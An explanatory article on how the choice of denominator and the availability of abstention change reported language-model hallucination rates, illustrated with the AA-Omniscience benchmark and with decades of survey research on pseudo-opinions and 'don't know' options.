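# How response format and abstention options change measured hallucination rates

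## What a hallucination rate counts

A hallucination is a false or unfounded statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting likely continuations, which can include a wrong date or a court case that never took place. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls hallucinations "plausible falsehoods". A hallucination rate is the share of a model's answers that are false. Developers and testing firms tend to publish it as a single percentage, which depends on both the model and how the tester put the questions.

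The response format is the kind of answer a model must give: free prose, a choice from a list, a short answer, or a form with fields. Some formats allow abstention, a response such as "I don't know" that gives no answer to the question. A forced-choice format, such as a multiple-choice question with no "unknown" option, offers only substantive answers, so a model has to pick one even when it has no idea which is correct.

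Survey researchers have studied the same problem in people since the 1960s. Respondents who know nothing about a subject will often give an opinion on it when the questionnaire has no "no opinion" option. The researchers' standard method is to give different versions of a question to random halves of a sample. This separates the effect of the question from the respondents' ignorance, and it also works on models.

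### Three totals to divide by

Any hallucination rate starts with sorting. A grader, either a person or another model, compares each response with a reference answer and files it as correct, wrong or abstained. The wrong answers go on top of the fraction. What goes underneath varies, and three totals are in use:

- all questions;
- attempted questions, which leaves out the abstentions;
- questions not answered correctly, which leaves out the correct answers and keeps the abstentions ("misses" from here on).

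Take two invented models and 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 36 | 40 |
| Abstained | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong out of all questions | 36% | 40% |
| Wrong out of attempted questions | 37.5% | 67% |
| Wrong out of misses | 90% | 50% |

The ranking of the two models depends on the denominator. Model A has the lower hallucination rate as a share of all questions and as a share of attempted questions. As a share of the questions each model failed to get right, B's rate is much lower, because B abstained on half of those questions and A on only one in ten.

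The rate over attempts is most useful to someone who reads a model's answers and acts on them: three in eight of A's answers are false, and two in three of B's. The rate over misses measures only how likely a model is to give a false answer, rather than abstain, when it doesn't get a question right.

A good argument for using the rate over misses is that it doesn't fall just because a tester adds easy questions or a model answers more of them correctly. Suppose the tester adds 100 easy questions and A gets them all right. A's rate over all questions halves to 18%, and its rate over attempts falls to about the same figure, even though its behavior on the harder questions hasn't changed. Its rate over misses stays at 90%.

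The drawback is that the denominator differs between models. A's 90% is computed over 40 questions and B's 50% over 80, and A answered at least 40 of B's misses correctly. The questions that the more knowledgeable model misses are probably harder. The rate over misses also treats every wrong answer as one where the model should have abstained. That is fair for a blind guess, but less obviously fair for an error that the model had no way of detecting, such as a mistake that many of its training documents repeat.

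A model that abstains on every question has a hallucination rate of 0% if the rate is calculated over all questions or over misses (questions not answered correctly), and an undefined rate if it is calculated over attempts. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of correct answers. None of the three rates counts a lucky guess as a hallucination, because the answer is scored as correct even though the model had no more basis for it than for its wrong answers.

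Under forced choice, a model attempts every question, so its hallucination rate is the same over all questions as over attempted questions. The rate over misses, which is the share of questions not answered correctly that received a wrong answer rather than an abstention, is 100% for every model that makes at least one mistake. This rate is informative only when the format lets the model decline to answer.

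### AA-Omniscience

The rate over misses has become prominent largely through its use in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models independently of their developers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. The firm also tried each question on models from several leading laboratories to keep the set difficult. Every question calls for a short, exact answer, such as the type of JavaScript error that results from using the delete operator on "super.prop". The models answer from memory,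 without search or other tools.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 1.1, is smaller, with 3,000 questions. The firm removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy to distinguish between models. It also repaired faulty questions and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

The Artificial Analysis prompt, which Jackson and colleagues print, names the topic and asks the model to "answer with JUST the answer (no explanation)". If the model does not know the answer or needs more context or tools, it should "be clear about this", since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This gives the model explicit permission to decline and a reason to do so, but the prompt does not explain the scoring or specify how sure the model should be before answering. (Elsewhere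 in the paper, Jackson and colleagues describe the instruction as telling models to answer only if confident, which is a little stronger than the actual wording.) OpenAI's factual quiz SimpleQA sorts responses in much the same way, but rates from tests with different prompts are different measurements even when their denominators match.

A second model does the grading, and it uses four grades instead of three. The extra one is "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail. Asked for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, where the reference answer is 24.8, a model that answers "25" gets this grade, and one that answers "28.0" is wrong. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstained, the published formula is

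$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Partial answers therefore count as misses but never as hallucinations, which lowers the hallucination rate of a model that is often nearly right. Graders also need a rule for separating wrong answers from abstentions. In one worked example from the grader's instructions, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment. The sample response begins by disclaiming knowledge, then offers Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet as possibilities. The grader must mark it as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct, so a model can suggest answers without risk of being marked wrong as long as it first says it doesn't know. Graders also make mistakes, which shift all of these rates.

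Artificial Analysis does not rank models on the hallucination rate alone. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones:

$$\text{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100, and in version 1.1 the firm calls it the Net Score. Model A from the invented example would get 24 and model B −20, so the index ranks the two models in the opposite order from the hallucination rate that appears beside it. A model that has probability $q$ of being right gains $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Answering therefore raises its expected score only when $q$ is above one half, a threshold the prompt doesn't state.

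A program that declined every question would score 0 on the index. In November 2025 that would have placed it fourth, because only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero. The best was Claude 4.1 Opus, at 4.8. No model declined nearly that often; the lowest attempt rate was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point, which would lower the break-even point to one third and put more models above zero.

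A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it answers few questions correctly. On an older leaderboard for the original questions, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, 1%, with the runner-up at 12%. A rate of 1% means that, for every 100 questions the model did not answer correctly, it abstained or gave a partial answer on 99. That is good behaviour in one sense, but it does not show how many questions the model could answer.

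In the 2025 paper's results, the ranking of two real models depends on the denominator, as it does for A and B. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. Grok 4, from xAI, got 39% right and had a rate of 64%. As a share of all questions, Haiku was wrong on about 22% and Grok 4 on about 39%, so Haiku still has the lower rate. As a share of attempted answers, leaving partial answers aside, Haiku has the higher rate, at about 58% wrong against about 50% for Grok 4. Jackson and colleagues class Haiku among the models with "higher reliability", which is true by their measure but not when only attempted answers are counted.

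Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. The share of correct answers has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A model that abstained on every question would get the full 5 points for avoiding hallucinations and none for correct answers. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would also get 5 points, all for correct answers.

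### The scores in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. In October it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. The leaderboard on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists much lower rates for two Google models at high effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

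A reader could easily take 59% to mean that most of what GPT-6.2 Astra produces is false. To find the share of all questions that a model got wrong, one needs its accuracy, and this follows from the rate and the Net Score together. Write $h$ for the hallucination rate, $s$ for the Net Score and $c$ for the share correct, all as fractions. The share wrong is $h(1-c)$, so $s = c - h(1-c)$, which gives

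$$c = \frac{s+h}{1+h}$$

Gemini 4 Carbon has a Net Score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, with a Net Score of 48, got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, at 68%. Its Net Score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%.

Argon's accuracy is at most about 48%, because the model is not among the top three on Net Score and so can't have scored above 46. The figures in GPT-6.2 Astra's row are ranges because they are based on an assumed accuracy of between 50% and 70%, which would be similar to that of the other leading models.

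| Model (effort) | Wrong out of misses | Correct | Wrong out of all questions | Wrong out of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | at most 48% | 2–4% | 4% or more |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 59% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 65% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | 50–70% (assumed) | 18–30% | 20–37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 69% | 68% | 22% | 24% |

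The conversions use rounded published figures and ignore partial answers in the last column, so they are accurate to about one percentage point.

The two Gemini models produce far fewer falsehoods than the other three, whichever denominator one uses. The order within each group is less certain. Claude Fable 5.1 has a clearly worse rate than GPT-6.2 Astra over misses, but if Astra's accuracy is below about 63%, Fable gave fewer wrong answers over the whole test. Carbon's rate over misses is nearly three times Argon's, but over all questions the gap is at most two percentage points, or about three allowing for rounding. If Argon got less than a third of the questions right, its answers were false more often than Carbon's.

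Carbon and Opus 5.5 make the most informative comparison because both have full figures. Per hundred questions, Opus 5.5 gave about seven more correct answers than Carbon and about thirteen more wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. It is a bad one under the Net Score, where an error cancels a correct answer. The hallucination rates alone, 50% against 11%, don't show this tradeoff.

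Some comparisons need no conversion between definitions. In September 2026, on the original question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose by four points. When a model gets more questions right and a smaller share of its misses are wrong answers, its hallucination rate must be lower under all three definitions.

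OpenAI's own figures for the same two models are far lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement. The first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and a copy from about three hours later gave 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same revision. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis agree that the newer model hallucinates less, but their rates for it, 2% and 51%, seem too far apart to be measuring the same thing.

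Most of the gap must come from which questions each firm asked, how it asked them, and what it counted as an error, because the difference in denominators can't explain a gap that wide. A rate of 51% of misses would equal 2% of all questions only if GPT-6 Astra had answered 96% of Artificial Analysis's questions correctly. The best accuracy on the autumn leaderboard is 68%, though on a harder set of questions.

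## Survey answers about organisations and laws that do not exist

A question about something that does not exist has no correct substantive answer, so the only appropriate response is some version of "I don't know". This makes it easy to score, because nobody can guess correctly and every answer that takes a side is unfounded. The rate of unfounded answers is therefore the same whether it is calculated over all questions or only over those not answered correctly. Survey researchers call a substantive answer to such a question a pseudo-opinion. "I oppose the act" reports an attitude, so it is not false in quite the way a wrong date is, but it is still unfounded because the act does not exist.

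### Converse and random answers

The research began with questions about real issues. The political scientist Philip Converse analyzed an election survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had flipped coins. The switches did not look like genuine changes of mind. The totals for and against hardly moved, so conversions in one direction would have had to cancel almost exactly those in the other. Answers from 1956 also predicted the 1960 answers about as well as answers from 1958 did, although real changes should accumulate over time.

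Converse's explanation, which Smith (1981) reviews in *Nonattitudes*, was that the public contains one group with fixed opinions and another with no opinion, whose members pick a side at random each time to be polite to the interviewer or to avoid looking ignorant. If a share $r$ of respondents picks at random between two sides, about half of them will switch the next time, so the share who switch is $r/2$. With 7 in 20 switching, $r$ is about 70%.

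Converse could also test the two-group model with the 1960 answers. Under the model, anyone who switched between 1956 and 1958 must belong to the random group, so their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 answer. This was almost exactly true for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business. It was close to true for the other questions, and Converse attributed the difference to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

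Critics agreed that people's answers were unstable but disputed that this showed a lack of real attitudes. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, rejected the idea that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes on policy. They argued that a person with a stable attitude can still give varying answers to a crude question. Others reanalyzed the same interviews and blamed the questions' wording. Questions about real issues can't easily settle the dispute, because vague wording and missing opinions both produce unstable answers. Showing that people don't know the facts doesn't settle it either, because, as Smith points out, a free-market conservative can sincerely oppose a higher minimum wage without knowing what the wage is.

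In 1956 the survey's interviewers introduced the questions by saying that "we don't expect everyone to have an opinion about all of these", and asked people without an opinion to say so. If Converse was right, a great many respondents answered at random even then, so permitting abstention may not be enough to get rid of such answers.

### The Public Affairs Act

Asking about an invented law removes the ambiguity, because no one can have a prior opinion on it. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local people about a 1975 Public Affairs Act that the researchers had made up. According to Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion*, the interviewer said, "Some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed," and then asked whether the respondent agreed or disagreed. A third of the sample (33%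 by Smith's account) took a side, split about evenly between agreeing and disagreeing. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions", according to *Vanity Fair*, a University of Cincinnati news item about the experiment (2019).

Other respondents got a no-opinion filter, a preliminary question that invited them to say they had no opinion. With the filter, up to 10% took a side, according to Psych Web's *Other Problems with Polls*. *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar drop, from around 30% to 10%, in a later experiment that Bishop's group published in 1983. The filter removed about two-thirds of the pseudo-opinions. The remaining tenth of respondents gave an opinion on the act after first claiming to have one.

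Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran a parallel experiment on a national sample, also published in 1980, with questions about an Agricultural Trade Act and a Monetary Control Act. Between 26 and 31% of respondents favored or opposed them, and a filter again cut the share to around one in ten. Both acts were real legislation at the time, although Andersen and colleagues call the Agricultural Trade Act "fictitious". Schuman and Presser accurately described them as "obscure acts". The confusion may come from a 2006 British survey that reused both names for bills that did not exist.

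A few of Schuman and Presser's respondents could in principle have heard of the legislation, so 26 to 31% is an upper limit on pseudo-opinions, whereas all of Bishop's 33% were pseudo-opinions. The figures are close, so this difference probably mattered little in practice.

Pollsters have repeated the exercise many times, and the rates vary widely. The highest well-known figure is also the oldest. In 1947 Sam Gill, a market researcher, reported that 70% of respondents had picked one of four opinions on a "Metallic Metals Act". Schuman and Presser considered this figure, as later writers retold it, apocryphal. More recent polls have found lower rates. Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, reported that 18% of British respondents to a YouGov poll took a side, with 9% for repeal and 9% against. In an American poll that HuffPost reported, 24% had a view on repealing a nonexistent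 Ukraine Administrative Adjustment Act, with 12% on each side.

The British survey of 2006 used no filter and got the lowest rates, 15% for a Monetary Control Bill and 11% for an Agricultural Trade Bill. But it offered "neither support nor oppose" as an answer, and between a fifth and a quarter of respondents chose that. Many of them were probably using the middle of the scale to avoid admitting that they had never heard of the bill. Graders have to decide whether to count those answers as abstentions, and counting them as opinions would more than double the rate.

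### Three ways to accept "don't know"

Surveys differ in how easy they make it to decline to answer. Declining is hardest when the interviewer reads out only the substantive answers and records "don't know" only if the respondent volunteers it. Other surveys list "don't know" or "no opinion" among the answers, which Hippler (1988), in *No Opinion Filters*, calls a "quasi-filter". Others use a "full filter", a separate question that first asks whether the respondent has an opinion at all. Hippler reports that the full filter generally produces a larger increase in "don't know" answers than the quasi-filter.

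More people go on to give a substantive answer when the filter question is "Do you have an opinion on this?" than when it is "Have you thought enough about this to have an opinion?" The second wording sets a higher standard for having an opinion and gives people a respectable reason for not having one. The AA-Omniscience prompt tells a language model to say so clearly if it does not know an answer. This is most like the introduction in Converse's survey, because it invites abstention in advance but does not make the model answer a separate question about whether it knows.

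Offering a "don't know" option also has a large effect on ordinary questions. In the 1978 General Social Survey, an American national survey, 4.7% of respondents said "don't know" when asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative without being offered that option, and 22.4% did when the interviewer offered it. *The Filter Question*, from Leiden University, describes a consensus that a filter leads about 20% of respondents to give no substantive answer, whatever the question is about. Bishop's filter moved about 23% of the sample, which is close to that figure. A shift of 20 points removes most of the answers about an invented law, where only a third of respondents answered to begin with, but only about a fifth of the answers to a question on which nearly everyone has a view.

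### Six invented bodies

The German experiment published in 2023 gives more detail because it used several invented names. In August 2019, Andersen and colleagues asked 1,288 members of an online panel, aged 18 to 69, whether their opinion of 14 organizations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Eight were real, including Greenpeace, the United Nations and the German armed forces. The researchers had made up the other six, and told the respondents so at the end.

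In this split-ballot experiment, a random half of the sample saw a "don't know" button throughout. The other half saw only the two opinions and could skip a question by clicking "continue", but nobody told them this. The figures below are the shares of each half who gave an opinion. The last column is the share of opinions that were positive in the half without the button, calculated from the published percentages.

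| Invented body | Opinion, no button | Opinion, with button | Positive, among opinions (no button) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 86% | 63% | 80% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% | 83% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% | 50% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% | 66% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% | 66% |
| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 40% | 7% | 58% |

Averaged over the six items, the button cut pseudo-opinions from about 66% to 30%. Andersen and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts for differences between items and for response speed, gives a similar effect of 35 percentage points. The button was only a listed option, the weaker of Hippler's two devices, yet it cut pseudo-opinions by more percentage points than Bishop's filter did. The proportional reduction was smaller, at a little over half compared with about two-thirds for the filter. The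 comparison is loose because the topics, countries and decades differ.

The name made at least as much difference as the button. The rate was 46 points higher for the Environmental Court than for the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation without the button, and 56 points higher with it. People who have never heard of an "Environmental Court" can still work out roughly what it would do and whether that sounds like a good thing. Germans know foundations like the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation, and two real ones on the list, named after Konrad Adenauer and Rosa Luxemburg, have ties to political parties. But nobody could tell from Herbert Schmaar's name which party, if any, his foundation would belong to.

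The "don't know" button was also less effective when the name was suggestive. It cut the number of opinions about the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation by more than four-fifths, but those about the Environmental Court by only about a quarter. Almost two-thirds of respondents still gave an opinion on the court when they could choose "don't know". The button seems to work best on people who realize they know nothing about the subject. Those who think they recognize the name don't see the option as meant for them.

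### Guessing at a meaning, or just answering quickly

Schuman and Presser's imputed-meaning hypothesis was that respondents "make an educated (though wrong) guess as to what the obscure acts represent" and then give a sincere opinion based on that guess. They thought Converse's picture of a mental coin flip was wrong for questions like these, because coin flips should have divided the answers evenly, but nearly two-thirds of those with an opinion supported the Agricultural Trade Act. Smith applies the hypothesis to the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. A respondent who wants lower inflation takes the name to mean a program against inflation, and so supports it.

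The lopsided totals don't rule out random answering, since Converse had pointed out that a biased coin is still random. Andersen and colleagues add that people who agree out of habit, or who prefer to say something nice, would also produce a majority in favor. An even split is also ambiguous. The German Nuclear Forum got equal numbers of positive and negative opinions, which could come from random answers or from a public divided over nuclear power.

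The balance of positive and negative answers changes with the clues, which counts against coin flipping, even with a biased coin. A habit of being positive should favor all six German bodies about equally, but the positive share ranged from 50% to 83%. The party experiments with the Public Affairs Act also support this. In the YouGov poll that Jones reported, 12% of Labour voters supported repeal and 11% opposed it when the question mentioned no party. When the question said that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, 10% supported it and 24% opposed it. When it said that some Labour politicians wanted repeal, 19% supported it and 4% opposed it. These subgroups are small and have wide margins of error, but the Washington Post had found the same pattern in 1995. When its question attributed the call for repeal to President Clinton, 43% of Americans gave an opinion, with Democrats agreeing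 and Republicans disagreeing.

Respondents do use what the question gives them, but it is less clear how much thought they put into their answers. Schuman and Presser had notes on 35 people who answered, most of whom had made remarks suggesting that they were trying to work out what the act was. Andersen and colleagues are not persuaded, because people may think aloud to look conscientious in front of an interviewer. They suspected that pseudo-opinions were mostly a form of satisficing, which is giving an acceptable answer with little effort. To check, they used an online survey with no interviewer, in which the software recorded how long each answer took.

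Respondents gave pseudo-opinions faster than they admitted ignorance, which suggests that they were not carefully constructing a meaning for the question. The probability of a pseudo-opinion fell by about one percentage point for each second that a respondent spent beyond their own average. People who were a second slower than others on average were three to four percentage points less likely to give one. The average answer took about three seconds, and 90% came within 5.25 seconds.

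These effects are small next to the 35 points from the button, and they may have another cause. Half of the sample had to discover that they could skip a question, and hesitating before clicking "continue" would slow their abstentions without reflecting careful thought. Andersen and colleagues found no sign that the effect of speed differed between the two halves, so this can't fully explain the effects. The small number of people who answered slowly is a harder problem. Among the slowest respondents, the probability of a pseudo-opinion seemed to rise again, as one would expect if a minority really were puzzling over the names.

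Andersen and colleagues combine the two explanations: respondents read a meaning into the name, but almost automatically. This seems right to me for the German data, or at least it is the only explanation that fits both the speed of the answers and the gap between the Environmental Court and the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation. Automatic answers are also less useful to a pollster. A considered guess about an unfamiliar law might at least measure someone's general attitude to laws of that kind, but a three-second reaction to the word "environmental" may not measure much.

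Low effort explains the results of the 2006 British survey less well. People who said they were more interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on the nonexistent bills, while those who did better on a short political quiz were less likely to. The effect of interest was stronger when the interviewer had asked about it first, perhaps because people who had just called themselves interested felt they ought to have a view. The interviews were face to face, so the pressure to seem informed was probably greater than for Germans clicking through a questionnaire alone.

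## Whether a "don't know" option hides real opinions and knowledge

On a question about an invented law, a "don't know" option can only improve the results, because every answer it removes was unfounded. On questions about real things, it may also hide opinions and knowledge, because some people may choose it to avoid the effort of working out their answer. Many survey researchers have therefore advised leaving the option off.

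### Declining to save effort

The advice is based on satisficing theory, which the psychologist Jon Krosnick set out for surveys in 1991. To answer a question properly, respondents must understand it, search their memory for relevant information, combine that information into a judgment, and match the judgment to one of the available answers. Respondents who are tired or bored may take these steps carelessly, or skip the memory search and the judgment and pick an answer that looks reasonable. Krosnick argued that they are more likely to do this when the question is hard, when they find this kind of thinking difficult, and when they have little reason to try.

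"Don't know" is a convenient answer for someone making little effort, since it needs no memory search and is unlikely to be challenged. If the interviewer doesn't offer it, they might think for a few more seconds and report a real opinion. They might also just pick a side, which is how Andersen and colleagues explained the fast answers about German organizations that didn't exist. Low effort can lead to either a "don't know" or an arbitrary choice, depending on which is easier to give.

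Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested the theory with experiments in household surveys from around 1990. Offering a "no opinion" option led more people to abstain, especially those with less schooling and those who reported putting less effort into their answers. People also chose it more often late in the questionnaire than early on.

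The effect of a question's position is better evidence of satisficing than the effects of schooling and interest. An hour of questions can tire people, but it shouldn't remove opinions they held at the start. People with less schooling, however, may abstain more because they have fewer opinions about policy, and people who don't care about a subject will tend to have no opinion on it and also make little effort.

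The most important test examined the answers that a "don't know" option removes. If the extra abstainers had no opinions, they would have picked at random without the option, and their answers would often have changed when interviewers asked again. Removing those answers should have made the rest more consistent, but Krosnick and colleagues found that the option reduced the number of answers without improving their quality.

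This is good evidence that people weren't answering at random, but consistent answers don't show that they had an opinion before the interviewer asked. They may construct the same opinion each time they see the question. Someone who has never heard of an "Environmental Court" will probably like the sound of it in June and again in September, for the same reason. Opinions constructed this way may still be useful to a pollster if people base them on their real values and not on one appealing word in the question.

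### The option in online surveys

These results had a large effect on survey practice. According to Elkjær and Wlezien's *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), it became conventional wisdom that a "don't know" option mainly invites satisficing, and survey organizations typically don't offer one on policy questions. The General Social Survey omits the option from attitude questions that people complete on their own, and lets them skip a question instead.

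Elkjær and Wlezien suspected that the older findings might not hold for online panels or for every subject. They registered their hypotheses in advance and, in late 2022, surveyed 4,810 Americans from an online panel matched to the adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. They asked each person whether they supported or opposed one policy on each of eight subjects, including abortion, the minimum wage and the federal estate tax. A random half also saw a "don't know" option below the two answers. The researchers told everyone beforehand that they could skip questions.

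The half of respondents without a "don't know" option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions (0.05%), while the half with it declined to answer 2,868 of the same number (15%). The share who declined was 38.5% on the estate tax, 20% on a cut to the capital gains tax, and between about 6% and 13% on the other six subjects. Unless everyone in the first half had an opinion on every subject, letting people skip questions does not replace a "don't know" option. Some people do volunteer "don't know" in telephone interviews. The median rate was about 4% in a large collection of mostly telephone polls that Elkjær and Wlezien use for comparison.

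Later in the survey, the researchers repeated three of the questions with the two versions swapped. One respondent had first answered "don't know" to a question about the estate tax. When the question was repeated without that option, the respondent wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid." The respondent could have skipped the question, but evidently didn't see skipping as a way to say "I don't know."

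The option also lowered average measured support for the policies from 67.3% to 58.8%, and on three subjects support was no longer a majority. Most of this drop comes from the denominator, as with hallucination rates, because abstainers stay in the total but no longer count as supporters. Among people who gave an opinion, the balance between support and opposition moved by only about one percentage point on average.

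That small shift bears on the dispute between the two theories. If abstainers are satisficers with ordinary opinions, removing the option adds supporters and opponents in the usual proportions, so the balance stays the same. If they have no opinion and pick at random, removing it pulls the balance toward 50–50. Let $w$ be the share of people who would decline if they could, and $g$ the fraction of those who pick at random when they can't. If support is $p$ among those who answer when the option is there, and the non-random abstainers share the general view, support without the option should be

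$$p' = (1-wg)\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}wg, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{p-p'}{w\,(p-\tfrac{1}{2})}.$$

If $w$ is 15%, support is about 68% and the shift is one point, $g$ is a little over a third. Elkjær and Wlezien estimate 37% under the same assumptions. By these estimates, most people who would have declined did have a preference, which is closer to Krosnick's position than to Converse's.

The estimate is imprecise, though. The one-point shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and with that much sampling error, $g$ could be anything from zero to roughly three-quarters. Only one of the eight subjects, COVID vaccine mandates, shifted significantly in the whole sample, by three points (p = 0.04), and one such result in eight tests is not surprising.

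The effects were clearer among people who knew little about politics. Elkjær and Wlezien asked everyone five factual questions at the end and classed the 18% who got at most one right as a low-information group. In this group, offering a "don't know" option moved opinion by 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill, 7.2 on abortion and 10 on the estate tax, all statistically significant. The group split almost evenly over keeping the estate tax without the option, but only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it when the option was offered. Opinion hardly moved on any of these subjects among people who got four or five questions right.

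The shift on the estate tax is larger than random answers alone would produce. In the low-information group, 56% declined to answer when they could. If all of them had flipped a coin when they couldn't decline, support for keeping the tax would have risen from 39% to about 45%, but it rose to nearly 50%. The difference is within the margin of error, but it's a reason not to read too much into the exact figure.

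The low-information group did not move in the predicted direction on three other subjects: capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that on these subjects people may have chosen "don't know" to save effort, or answered from a simple cue when that option wasn't offered. Vaccine mandates and border security were constantly in the news, so people who couldn't name an officeholder could still have had a view on them. That explanation works less well for the capital gains tax, which drew more "don't know" answers than any other subject except the estate tax.

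The "don't know" option affects some groups more than others, so it also changes the apparent differences between them. The gap between the low- and high-information groups changed by more than five points on four of the eight subjects. On abortion and infrastructure, the format determined which group appeared more supportive. A researcher using only forced-choice questions could report a difference of opinion that partly reflected how many people in each group were guessing.

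The survey also asked people who had given an opinion how sure they were of it. Those who had been given the option to decline were surer, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien treat this as evidence against a pure satisficing account, in which people decline only to save effort, because they take that account to imply nothing about confidence. The evidence seems weaker than that, because a faint opinion probably takes more effort to retrieve than a strong one. People who decline to save effort would therefore also tend to be the less confident ones.

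Asking respondents how confident they were did not identify those who would have declined to answer. On the estate tax, respondents said they were fairly or extremely sure of 79% of answers, but 38.5% of respondents declined when they had the option. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have said they were at least fairly sure of an answer they would have been willing to withhold.

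People can also choose "don't know" to hide an opinion, rather than because they lack one or want to avoid the effort of answering. Elkjær and Wlezien cite work by the political scientist Adam Berinsky, who found that a "don't know" option let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers about racial integration.

### Partial knowledge in quizzes

Because factual questions have correct answers, researchers can check what abstainers know. The political scientist Jeffery Mondak argued that quizzes with a "don't know" option underestimate how much the public knows about politics. He thought many people who choose that option have partial knowledge and would do better than chance if they answered. Whether they answer depends on personality, so a quiz measures boldness as well as knowledge and makes groups of cautious people look less informed than they are. Mondak recommended multiple-choice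 questions without a "don't know" option, as in educational testing.

The argument contains two claims, one about fairness and one about hidden knowledge. Suppose two people each know four answers on a 10-question quiz with three choices per question, and neither has any partial knowledge of the other six. One guesses on those six and gets two right by luck, for a score of 6. The other says "don't know" six times and scores 4. The difference is entirely due to willingness to guess. Making both guess would bring their scores to about 6, which is fair between them but credits each with about two answers they don't know.

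A grader can also make the scores equal by subtracting the number of wrong answers divided by $k-1$, where $k$ is the number of choices, because a blind guesser gets $k-1$ questions wrong for every one right. The guesser in the example has 4 wrong answers and loses 2 points, which leaves a score of 4, the same as the abstainer's. Since a grader can correct the unfairness this way, it is a weak reason to remove the option. Partial knowledge would be a better reason, because someone who could rule out one of the three choices would get half of their guesses right, and would lose points by abstaining even under the corrected score.

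Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2007), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, looked for this partial knowledge by offering people a "don't know" option and then asking those who chose it for their best guess. The guesses were statistically no better than chance. The experiment could have missed a small amount of knowledge, but if abstainers had usually been able to rule out a wrong choice, their guesses should have beaten chance. Sturgis and colleagues advised caution about Mondak's recommendation.

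In two experiments on national samples, published in 2011, Robert Luskin and John Bullock randomly varied whether a quiz's wording encouraged or discouraged "don't know" answers. They used both multiple-choice questions and open-ended ones, where respondents had to supply the answer themselves. Discouraging "don't know" produced more correct answers on both kinds. *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011), a blog post about the study, quotes their conclusion that this made the public look more knowledgeable, but "only slightly so" on the open-ended questions and "spuriously so" on the multiple-choice ones.

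The experiment can distinguish lucky guesses from hidden knowledge because it used both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. If 30 people in 100 stop saying "don't know" and guess blindly among three choices, about 10 of them will be right, and the public will seem 10 points better informed. On an open-ended question, such as who holds a certain office, a blind guess is almost never right, so any gain must come from people who had some idea of the answer. That gain was small, so there can't have been many of them. Luskin and Bullock told readers to "look elsewhere" for "large caches of hidden knowledge".

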